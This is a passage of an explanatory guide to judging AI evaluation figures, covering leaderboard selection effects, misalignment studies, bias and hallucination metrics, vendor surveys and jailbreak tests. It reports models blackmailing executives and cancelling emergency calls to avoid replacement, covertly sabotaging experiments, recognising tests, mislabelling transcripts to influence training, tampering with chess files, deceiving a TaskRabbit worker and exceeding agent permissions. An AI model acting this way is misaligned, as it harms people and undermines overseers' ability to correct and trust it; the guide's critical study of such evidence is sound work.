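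The prediction fails if readers don't know whether a result exists, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985 for companies' disclosures to investors. Suppose there are now ten labs, two at each rate, and only one lab in each pair has run the test. The five untested labs have nothing to publish. The tested labs with 8% and 10% can also stay silent, because readers can't tell them apart from the untested ones. The seven silent labs average about 6.9%, so a lab that published 8% would look worse than a silent one. Readers should therefore raise their estimate for a silent lab from 6% to only 6.9%, even though two of the seven are concealing a bad result.

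Unravelling also requires that labs lose little by publishing. A lab may keep a good result private because writing it up would take staff away from the next model or give a rival useful information. It also requires that readers can check what labs publish, since otherwise a lab with a rate of 10% could announce 2%, and that readers agree on which results are bad news. Google DeepMind reportedly held back research on flaws in OpenAI's models, and a reader who took the silence as bad news about Gemini would have been wrong.

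Silence is more informative when outsiders know that a result exists and would be easy to release. Google's silence about its Gemini 2.5 Pro results nearly met both conditions, because the company had said that the tests were finished. Some suspicion was reasonable, and it grew more reasonable as the weeks passed, but a backlog could also have caused the delay, and Google published a report later that month. Withdrawing from a comparison after joining it, as some makers of legal AI tools have done, is stronger evidence, though a company may do so because it objects to the method. If a lab has never mentioned a test, its silence is very weak evidence.

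### Attempts left out of the published result

A company can also publish a true result and leave out the attempts that went worse. The best-documented case in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena. Users enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses a statistical method to turn these votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

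Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before launch. The site published a score only for the version that the developer released, so a developer could test several and choose the highest-scoring one. To count these private versions, they collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all tested in March shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. They also attributed 16 versions on the site's leaderboard for image tasks to Meta, bringing its total to 43. They found none from academic labs.

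*The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the number 27 in the abstract of its later conference version, but describes the company only as "one provider" that released a second-place model.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company that ran the site, disputed several claims but not the count of 27. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It agreed to state explicitly that everyone could test several versions.

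The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. The preprint gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, though both figures appear to come from the same simulation. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much variation in scores the researchers had assumed. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

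### How much the best of many attempts exaggerates

A model's measured score is its true level plus an error due to chance, such as which users happened to vote. The standard error is the typical size of that error. Picking the most favourable of several honest measurements exaggerates the result, as in rating shopping. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions scores on average 1.54 standard errors above its true level, and the highest-scoring of 27 scores about 2.0 above.

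These figures come from a standard formula. For *n* versions, the average excess is the integral over all values of *x* of

*n* · *x* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1)

where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*. Any of the *n* versions can be the winner, φ(*x*) is how likely it is to have an error of *x*, and the last term is the chance that all the others have smaller errors.

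To turn standard errors into points, we need to know how noisy the scores are. Singh and colleagues measured this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, as is usual, the standard error was about 11 points. Scores with more votes are less noisy, so the table also gives the excess for a standard error of 5 points.

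| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 5 | In points, if the standard error is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests is therefore what one would expect with a standard error of 5. Luck could plausibly add 10 to 20 points to the highest score among 27 equally good versions. That is far below the 100 points in the preprint, but still enough to pass several competitors.

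LMArena also objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could publish only the higher score would still have gained 17 points without having a better model.

In practice, a developer's versions differ in quality. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good, and users do benefit if they get the better version. But a ranking that compares one company's best of 27 versions with another's only one favours the first company. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, was disappointed that LMArena's first response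 did not address this point. He added that seeing the unpublished scores would help people judge how reliably a company builds good models.

New votes reduce the effect of luck on the winning version's score, because chance is as likely to lower the score in the new votes as to raise it. LMArena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would halve the part of the score that came from luck. But readers still wouldn't see the scores of the other versions.

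Private testing may also help a developer train its models, because the developer sees the questions that users ask. In their own experiment, the researchers collected 5.9% of the site's questions with one version and 19.4% with three. Training a model partly on data from the site raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate benchmark with similar questions. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model grader instead of human voters, so the improvement might not carry over to the leaderboard.

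Eight of the 13 researchers, including all three contacts for the paper, worked for Cohere or its research arm. Cohere develops language models and competes with the companies the paper criticises. A reader who listed Cohere's interests in advance would have expected the paper to find that the leaderboard favours larger rivals. The paper discloses that some of its authors had submitted models to the site, and says that this experience prompted the study. LMArena pointed out that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025. The paper counts four on the main leaderboard and describes them as part of its experiments. LMArena also had an interest, since its ranking is worth little if the largest labs stop taking part.

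Both sides agree that developers could test several versions and publish only one score, which is enough to show that readers were missing information. The claim of a 100-point gain has much weaker support, and it is also the claim that would hurt Cohere's competitors most.

The same arithmetic applies to findings about behaviour, whether reassuring or alarming. Suppose ten versions of a chatbot all make up a source in 10% of answers, and a producer tests each on its own random sample of 400 questions. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A lab that publishes only the lowest rate will report about 7.7% on average, while a security startup that publishes only the highest will report about 12.3%. If all the versions answer the same questions, their sampling errors are partly shared, and the gap between the lowest and highest rates is usually smaller.

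### Questions to ask about the number of attempts

A published result should answer four questions:

1. **How many runs did the producer make?** Look for the average of all of them as well as the best or worst.
2. **How many models, versions and settings did it test?** A claim about "leading models" may describe the two that behaved most strikingly out of 12.
3. **How many measures did it try?** One set of answers can yield separate scores for flattery, false statements, refusals and tone.
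4. **Did it record the plan first?** Look for a dated preregistration and compare its main measure with the one in the headline. An earlier report by the same producer can partly take its place, if it used the same test and scoring.

A researcher who tests three models with four ways of wording the questions and five measures has 60 results to choose from. If none reflects a real effect but each has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck, about three will look significant on average. If the results are also independent, the chance that at least one will is 95%. The appendix and any published code may show how many of the 60 the researcher examined.

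Making many attempts is legitimate if the aim is to learn whether a failure can happen at all. A tester who tries 500 prompts and finds one that makes a model reveal a password has found a real weakness. But the tester should report that it took 500 prompts and shouldn't present the failure as typical.

If the producer doesn't give the number of attempts, a reader can work out how many it would take for luck alone to explain the result. Suppose a new model scores higher than an older one whose true level is well known. If the two are equally good, the best of about four attempts will lead by one standard error on average, and any company could make four attempts in an afternoon. An average lead of two standard errors takes about 27 attempts, the number Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta, and a lead of three takes more than 400.

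## Checking the scenario, the comparison and the scoring

A producer can report every run it made and still mislead readers, because the design of a test can largely determine its result. Someone has to invent the situation, choose what to compare the model with, decide what counts as a failure and pick the total that the failures are divided by. People can make all of these choices honestly and still affect the result. Readers can judge how much a choice mattered by looking at what happened when someone changed it.

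### The blackmail study

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. The best-known test worked like this:

1. The researchers put a model in charge of email at a fictional company. In some versions they also gave it a goal, such as serving American interests.
2. The model read emails showing that the company would soon replace it with another AI system.
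3. Other emails revealed that the person responsible for the replacement was having an affair.
4. The researchers recorded whether the model threatened to expose the affair to prevent its replacement.

In a more extreme test, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. The rates below come from Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025) and Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*. Willison notes that the published charts used 100 runs per model.

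| Model | Blackmailed | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

With 100 runs, a measured rate of 96% has a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%. But that interval only covers repeats of the same scenario, and changing the scenario made a much bigger difference. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest rate in the first column and the highest in the second. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the emergency call. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, misunderstood the original blackmail test, so Anthropic left them out of the main results and gave them an adapted version. In that version, they blackmailed in 9% and 1% of runs, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12%, according to iAfrica.

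Anthropic was open about how artificial the tests were. The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. They had also put the important facts close together, which may have encouraged the models to use everything they were given. They called the server-room test "extremely contrived" and knew of no real case of this kind of behaviour.

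The study therefore supports the claim that safety training in mid-2025 did not reliably prevent such behaviour, since a contrived scenario is enough to show this. But the study is not evidence that AI models usually blackmail people who threaten to replace them.

### Anecdotes and missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised the wider field that includes the blackmail study. It compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were excited by striking moments, such as a chimp called Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had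 been prompting the signs without realising it.

Some famous stories about AI have a similar weakness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The model posed as a blind person who needed help with a test designed to block bots. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

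Summerfield and colleagues also found that many studies lacked a control condition, a version of the test that leaves out only the suspected cause. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and then tell it to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working. To check whether a desire to survive is the cause, they could tell the model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If it wavered just as often, the shutdown result would show only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently.

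Critics of the blackmail study said its design closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study therefore showed little about how often models would behave this way in a less contrived situation.

The complaint that the evidence is anecdotal is weak here, because Anthropic ran each test many times and released the code. The server-room test also had a control condition, in which Anthropic removed any reason to want the executive dead. It excluded models that still cancelled the call in more than 1% of those runs, so general mistakes in operating the system can't explain the high rates. The complaint that the tests are contrived is much stronger, and Anthropic had largely conceded it.

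Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the reply that a single example is enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. They compared a single example to a tennis player wrongly calling one serve out, which could be cheating or a mistake. Only a pattern of bad calls can show which. They were more sympathetic to the argument that AI changes too quickly for researchers to wait for every possible control, but thought the field had put too much weight on speed.

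### Why later models scored zero

Later tests of the same scenarios produced almost no blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail test and one about leaking files to a competitor, with a preregistered prediction about how a new prompting method would affect the results. Every model refused to leak the files. In the blackmail test, the models refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's own test.

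A blackmail rate of zero needs as much scrutiny as one of 96%. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented dilemmas similar to the test. In the paper's experiments, this kind of training reduced bad behaviour on the test but not on separate measures unlike the training. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Anthropic says it used the dilemmas only for those two models. It found that broader training, such as examples of Claude advising users on ethical problems, worked better on the separate measures too, so later models' rates of zero are more reassuring.

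Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. In the original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it had written in its reasoning that the situation was real. In a discussion of *From 8B to Frontier*, another outside retest, one of the researchers said that the latest Claude and GPT models seemed very good at telling tests from real use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when the internal activity associated with recognising a test was suppressed.

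The artificial set-up could make the measured rate too high by leaving the model few alternatives, or too low by giving it cues that it is being tested. Adjusting the published number cannot correct for both.

Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for scenarios that produced new failures. In one, an AI agent working at an AI company had to run an experiment it objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in one, while ten other models never did. But the researchers had developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warned that the rates should not be used to rank models, since a different version might have produced failures in a different model. And with only 20 runs, a model that never sabotaged the work could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

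### From a test rate to ordinary use

To estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, a reader needs to know how often the tested situation arises and how often the model misbehaves when it does. Suppose companies give AI agents 10 million tasks a year. If one task in a million resembles the blackmail test, a 96% rate means about ten blackmail attempts. If one in 10,000 does, the same rate means 960. The study measured the 96% rate but did not estimate how often such situations arise.

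Real incidents can show that agents also misbehave outside constructed tests. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used free software package, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to try to reverse the decision. One incident can't establish a rate, but nobody had set up this situation to provoke the agent.

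When a study reports a striking rate, a reader can check the method for what alternatives the model had and whether the test was also run with one detail changed. If it wasn't, the rate describes only one scenario.

### Comparing an AI system with doctors

A comparison can also favour one side if the two sides work under different conditions. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a diagnostic system that coordinates existing AI models. It works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests, each with an estimated cost, before giving a diagnosis. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) announced for Microsoft that the system had diagnosed up to 85% of very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

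The 21 physicians in that test averaged 20%, according to Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026). But they had to work without the textbooks, search engines and colleagues that doctors normally use for a case they don't recognise. Microsoft's October 2026 paper in Science added physicians who could use textbooks and search the web. *Better Than Doctors* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the new scores.

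| | 2025 preprint | 2026 paper in Science |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | Up to 85.5% | 83% |
| Physicians without references | 20% | 22% |
| Physicians with textbooks and web search | Not reported | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Not reported | 80% |
| Physicians, emergency cases | Not reported | 47% |

On the journal cases, the system scored 3.8 times as high as the physicians, but only 2.3 times as high when they were given references. On the emergency cases, it scored 1.7 times as high. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, while Park's report led with 3.7 times. Both figures are defensible, but they measure different things. The lower one is more useful to a patient, whose doctor can look things up.

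The AI system kept its lead in the fairer comparison, and 47 percentage points is a very large gap. But Park cites TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, while hospitals send cases this difficult to specialists or teams. The published scores don't show how much of the gap specialists would close. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

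*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 preprint, also tested OpenAI's o3 model without Microsoft's system around it, a comparison that got less attention. By itself, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases at an estimated $7,850 per case. Microsoft's system reached 85.5% at $7,184, or 79.9% at $2,397. Most of the lead over physicians therefore came from a model anyone could use. Microsoft's system either raised accuracy by about seven percentage points or cut testing costs by more than two-thirds. A hospital choosing between products would learn more from these figures than from the comparison with physicians.

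A reader can check the comparison by listing what each side was allowed to use and then asking which options they would be choosing between. For a hospital, those are probably its own doctors with and without the system.

### Two tests for political bias

Scoring is harder to check when the behaviour has no agreed definition. In autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in their own models. Both companies had a reason to want a reassuring result. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), a US executive order in July aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government but did not make clear how companies could comply. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's announcement came while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign on the issue.

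| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, written by OpenAI | Pairs from opposing viewpoints, compiled by Anthropic |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models compared | Four from OpenAI | Two from Anthropic and four from rivals |
| Second grader | None reported | GPT-5, on 250 prompts |
| Main result | GPT-5 about 30% less biased than earlier models | Claude 95% even-handed |

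OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics, with five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader scored answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI based the scoring on its own published rules for how its models should behave. The 30% improvement therefore means GPT-5 follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity more closely than its predecessors did. OpenAI did not test Claude or Gemini, so readers can't use the result to compare their bias with ChatGPT's.

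The improvement is also small in absolute terms. The older models' worst scores were 0.138 and 0.107, so a 30% reduction from that level is three or four hundredths of a point. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

Anthropic tests models by giving them similar requests for help from opposing political sides and checking whether the answers are of the same quality. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for the two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Including rivals makes the test more informative, and the fact that two of them beat Claude is some evidence that Anthropic did not tune the test to make Claude win. But Anthropic was also training Claude to be even-handed in this sense, and the rivals' developers may have had other aims. For instance, OpenAI's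 list of biases includes amplifying the user's slant, which a comparison between two answers might miss.

Anthropic then had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers. GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains why. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not really do what the user had asked, or one argument was noticeably better developed than the other. Claude marked such pairs down. Both graders had the same written instructions but gave different weight to the quality of the arguments. Llama 4's low score is therefore partly due to how strictly Claude interpreted "even-handed".

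### When a model does the grading

A model grader might favour answers written by itself or a related model because they fit its standard for a good answer. In *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1*, Shen, Appel and colleagues (2025) report that even-handedness scores from the Claude and GPT-5 graders correlated at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement about which answers are better or worse. The correlation was 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

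These correlations are fairly high, but they don't rule out favouritism. Two graders can agree on most answers and still each give a small bonus to their own company's model. When the leading models are only a few points apart, a small bonus could change their ranking.

A better check compares the gap between two models under each grader. The numbers here are invented:

1. The Claude grader gives Claude 95 and GPT-5 89, a lead of 6 points for Claude.
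2. The GPT-5 grader gives Claude 92 and GPT-5 91, a lead of 1 point.
3. The difference is 5 points, which is how far the graders disagree in the direction of their own models.

Subtracting one lead from the other removes any general strictness, since a harsh grader marks both models down. The result doesn't show which grader is responsible for the 5 points, or whether the cause is favouritism or a real difference in standards. Having people score a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them could help settle this.

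Lynch and colleagues found a different kind of grader bias, in which a model changes its verdict because of the verdict's consequences. They had models run a simulated test of an AI agent that refused an instruction, and then label the agent as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the graders learned that developers would use this label to train the agent to stop refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made no such errors. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would remove the refusals, the errors disappeared.

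In a simpler version, in which graders read a finished transcript and could decline to label it, most Claude models usually declined. They still gave a wrong "compliant" label in 4% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. The finding is more credible because it is awkward for Anthropic, which uses Claude models as graders. It shows that a grader can describe an answer accurately and still give it the wrong score, so readers should look for a human check of the scores, not only of the grader's explanations. It does not show that the political-bias scores are wrong, because those graders had a different task.

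Human scoring rules can be just as debatable. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study of models that cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. The study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such a move could simply be a bad one. The wider definition hardly mattered for o3, because it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, but it could have created the finding if the result had been less clear-cut.

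### What the percentage is a percentage of

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so most of those answers gave it little opportunity to be biased. If one answer in 100 concerns politics, 0.01% of all answers is 1% of the political ones, and if only one in 1,000 does, it is 10%. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

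The denominator of a percentage causes even more confusion when the percentage measures "hallucination", the usual term for inventing facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. In November 2026 the firm gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, which does not mean that 59% of the model's answers were false. If a model with that rate answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it gets 59% of the other 40 wrong, which is 23.6 of the original 100, and declines the remaining 16.4.

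*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, gives both accuracy and hallucination rates for some older models. If every question counts as right, wrong or declined, those two rates are enough to work out the other percentages.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Declined, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
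| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate and gave the fewest wrong answers, but the answers it did give were wrong slightly more often than GPT-5's. The hallucination rate is useful to a company that wants a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the last column, which shows how often the answers given were wrong.

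The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of the 60 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. A new version learns the answers to 20 of the questions the old one declined and still gets 30 wrong. Its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

Vectara, a company that helps businesses build AI systems on their own documents, uses the same term for something else. Its leaderboard gives each model an article to summarise and checks whether the summary is consistent with it. The models don't need to remember any facts, because they are given the source. A summary passes if it faithfully repeats a false statement from the article, but can fail if it adds a true fact from elsewhere. The same model can therefore have a low rate on this test and a high one from Artificial Analysis.

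Vectara's definition suits its business. Vectara's *Cut the Bull* explains that the measure shows how well a model works in systems that retrieve documents and then summarise them, which is what the company sells. The test is useful to anyone building such a system, but outsiders can't fully repeat it. DEV.co's *Hallucination leaderboard* notes that the test's more than 7,700 articles are not public and that the free version of Vectara's scoring model may perform differently from the one used for the leaderboard. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers say they developed a new grader, based on human-labelled examples, because existing detection methods had limitations.

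A reader can avoid most of these mistakes by rewriting a percentage as a full sentence, such as "the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly". If the source doesn't give enough information to finish the sentence, the reader can't compare the figure with anyone else's.

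## Tracing figures from consultancies and security vendors to their source

Many striking percentages about AI come from companies that sell security or advice. By the time a reader sees one, several articles may have repeated it, each in slightly different words. Five steps recover what it originally meant:

1. Find the first appearance. Follow the footnote or link, then that page's footnote, until the trail ends. If there is no footnote, search for the number together with the most distinctive words near it.
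2. Read the question. For a survey, find the exact wording and all the answers people could choose. For a test, find the prompts and the definition of a failure.
3. Check the sample. Find out how many people or prompts there were and how the producer chose them.
4. Work out who sold what to whom. Someone paid for the work and someone carried it out, and both usually have a product.
5. Put the original sentence next to the repeated one and mark every word that changed.

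### The claim that 80% of organisations have met risky AI agents

In October 2025 McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, a guide for technology leaders, stated that 80% of organisations had encountered "risky behaviors" from AI agents, such as exposing data or entering systems without authorisation. A footnote in an edited version, published under the same title on a conference organiser's website (Klein, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), attributes the figure to a May 2025 survey for SailPoint, which sells software that controls who and what can use a company's systems.

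The firm Dimensional Research surveyed 353 people for SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025) and gave them a token payment. All had security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The firm asked them what their company's agents had done "beyond its intended scope" and let them choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accessed unintended systems | 39% |
| Accessed inappropriate data | 33% |
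| Allowed downloads of inappropriate data | 32% |
| Shared inappropriate data | 31% |
| Used the internet | 26% |
| Revealed access credentials | 23% |
| Ordered something | 16% |
| Other | 4% |
| Never performed an unintended action | 20% |

SailPoint got its 80% by subtracting the chart's last row from 100%. The chart shows no "I don't know" option for this question, although several other questions in the survey had one, so people who were unsure may have ended up in the 80%. Using the internet also counted towards the 80%, though many companies would not call it risky. At most 26% of respondents can have chosen only that answer. If everyone chose at least one answer, between 54% and 80% reported something else. The question did not cover how often these things happened or whether they did any harm.

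"Organisations" is also too broad. Only 82% of the respondents said their company used AI agents. If the 80% covered the whole sample, nearly every company with agents would have had to see one overstep. More likely, only companies with agents answered the question, which would make the share of the whole sample about 66%. Among organisations in general it must have been lower still. According to Particle News, McKinsey's own research found 23% of organisations scaling up an agent system and 39% experimenting with one, so at most 62% could have had trouble with agents of their own.

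All three firms had something to gain from a high number. SailPoint ends its report by telling companies they must buy the kind of product it sells. Dimensional Research describes its work as marketing research for technology companies, and McKinsey advises businesses on adopting agents.

SailPoint changed the survey's wording in a press release issued the day the survey came out. Respondents had chosen answers about "unintended" systems and agents that "revealed" credentials, but SailPoint called the systems "unauthorized" and wrote that people had "tricked" the agents. Two days later, the website Digit ran a headline about "rogue actions". That headline appears in the OECD's *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption* (2025), an entry in a database that classifies news automatically. The software labelled the coverage an "AI incident", although it was about a survey.

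After McKinsey used the figure, others began to credit McKinsey with it. Techsoma, a technology news site, attributed it to "McKinsey's research" that same month. The host of a McKinsey podcast, *Trust in the age of agents*, introduced it with "Our research shows". The transcript has a footnote there, but a listener would not hear it. When asked for an example, the McKinsey partner on the programme described two cases from Anthropic, including the blackmail test, and none from the companies surveyed. The host then pointed out that both cases were simulations.

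In March 2026, Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* repeated the 80% figure in words close to McKinsey's without naming a source. Velatir, which sells AI governance tools, credited the figure to Stanford HAI, which would send readers to the wrong institution's reports. CFO Dive handled the survey better, naming SailPoint and reporting the 23% figure for revealed credentials as a separate result.

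### What a survey of managers measures

SailPoint's respondents reported what they knew or believed about their agents. An unintended action would normally show up in the survey only if someone noticed it and the respondent heard about it and judged it out of scope. Only 52% said their company could track all the data its agents accessed, so many could have missed real incidents. Others may have reported suspicions. The 80% could therefore be too low or too high.

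The figure is also a percentage of companies, which is a poor measure of how often an agent misbehaves. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. A company that gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once, and one that gives it 16,000 has about an 80% chance. The share of companies that have seen an incident will rise as they use agents more, even if the agents get no worse.

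Small changes in the answer options can greatly change a survey's result. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported in 2026 that 8% of organisations said their agents never exceeded their permissions. SailPoint's method of subtraction would turn this into 92% with misbehaving agents, but respondents had other options, and 53% said it happened occasionally or sometimes. The association also published two surveys in April 2026 that asked about security incidents involving agents in the past year. In one, 65% of organisations had had an incident. In the other, which the security company Zenity commissioned, the figure was 47%, according to BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations*.

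Managers can also be wrong about their own workplaces. Raconteur describes a 2026 report by Okta, another identity-security company, in which 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's oversight of AI while 52% of knowledge workers were using unapproved AI tools.

Surveys are more reliable on matters that managers know at first hand, such as whether their company has a policy on AI agents. SailPoint's finding that 44% had one therefore deserves more trust than its 80% figure. Researchers need agents' activity logs or a test to measure how often they misbehave.

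### Two vendors test DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later, two security vendors published tests of it using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. The program succeeded against R1 all 50 times. They ran the same test on five other models, which SecurityWeek lists as Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

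R1's 100% looks worse next to some of these models than others. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* compared R1 with OpenAI's o1, at 26%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 36%. But GPT-4o's rate was 86%, and Futurism noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 had reached 96%. With 50 prompts, Llama resisted only two more attacks than R1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama's score also weakens Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may have compromised R1's safety, since Meta had not used those methods.

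A 100% success rate means that the program got R1 to answer all 50 requests. R1 might have refused some of them if someone had simply asked. Cisco did not state how many attempts the program made per request.

The second vendor's report, Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025), compared R1 with o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on five tests. The text gives success rates but not the number of prompts. Enkrypt AI's CBRN test covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, although CBRN usually stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

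| Test | Attacks that worked on R1 | Compared with o1 | Compared with GPT-4o | Compared with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 83% | Similar | Similar | 3 times |
| Insecure code | 78% | 4.5 times | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |
| Harmful content | 45% | 11 times | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| CBRN | 13% | 3.5 times | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | 2.5 times | 4.5 times | Claude almost never failed |

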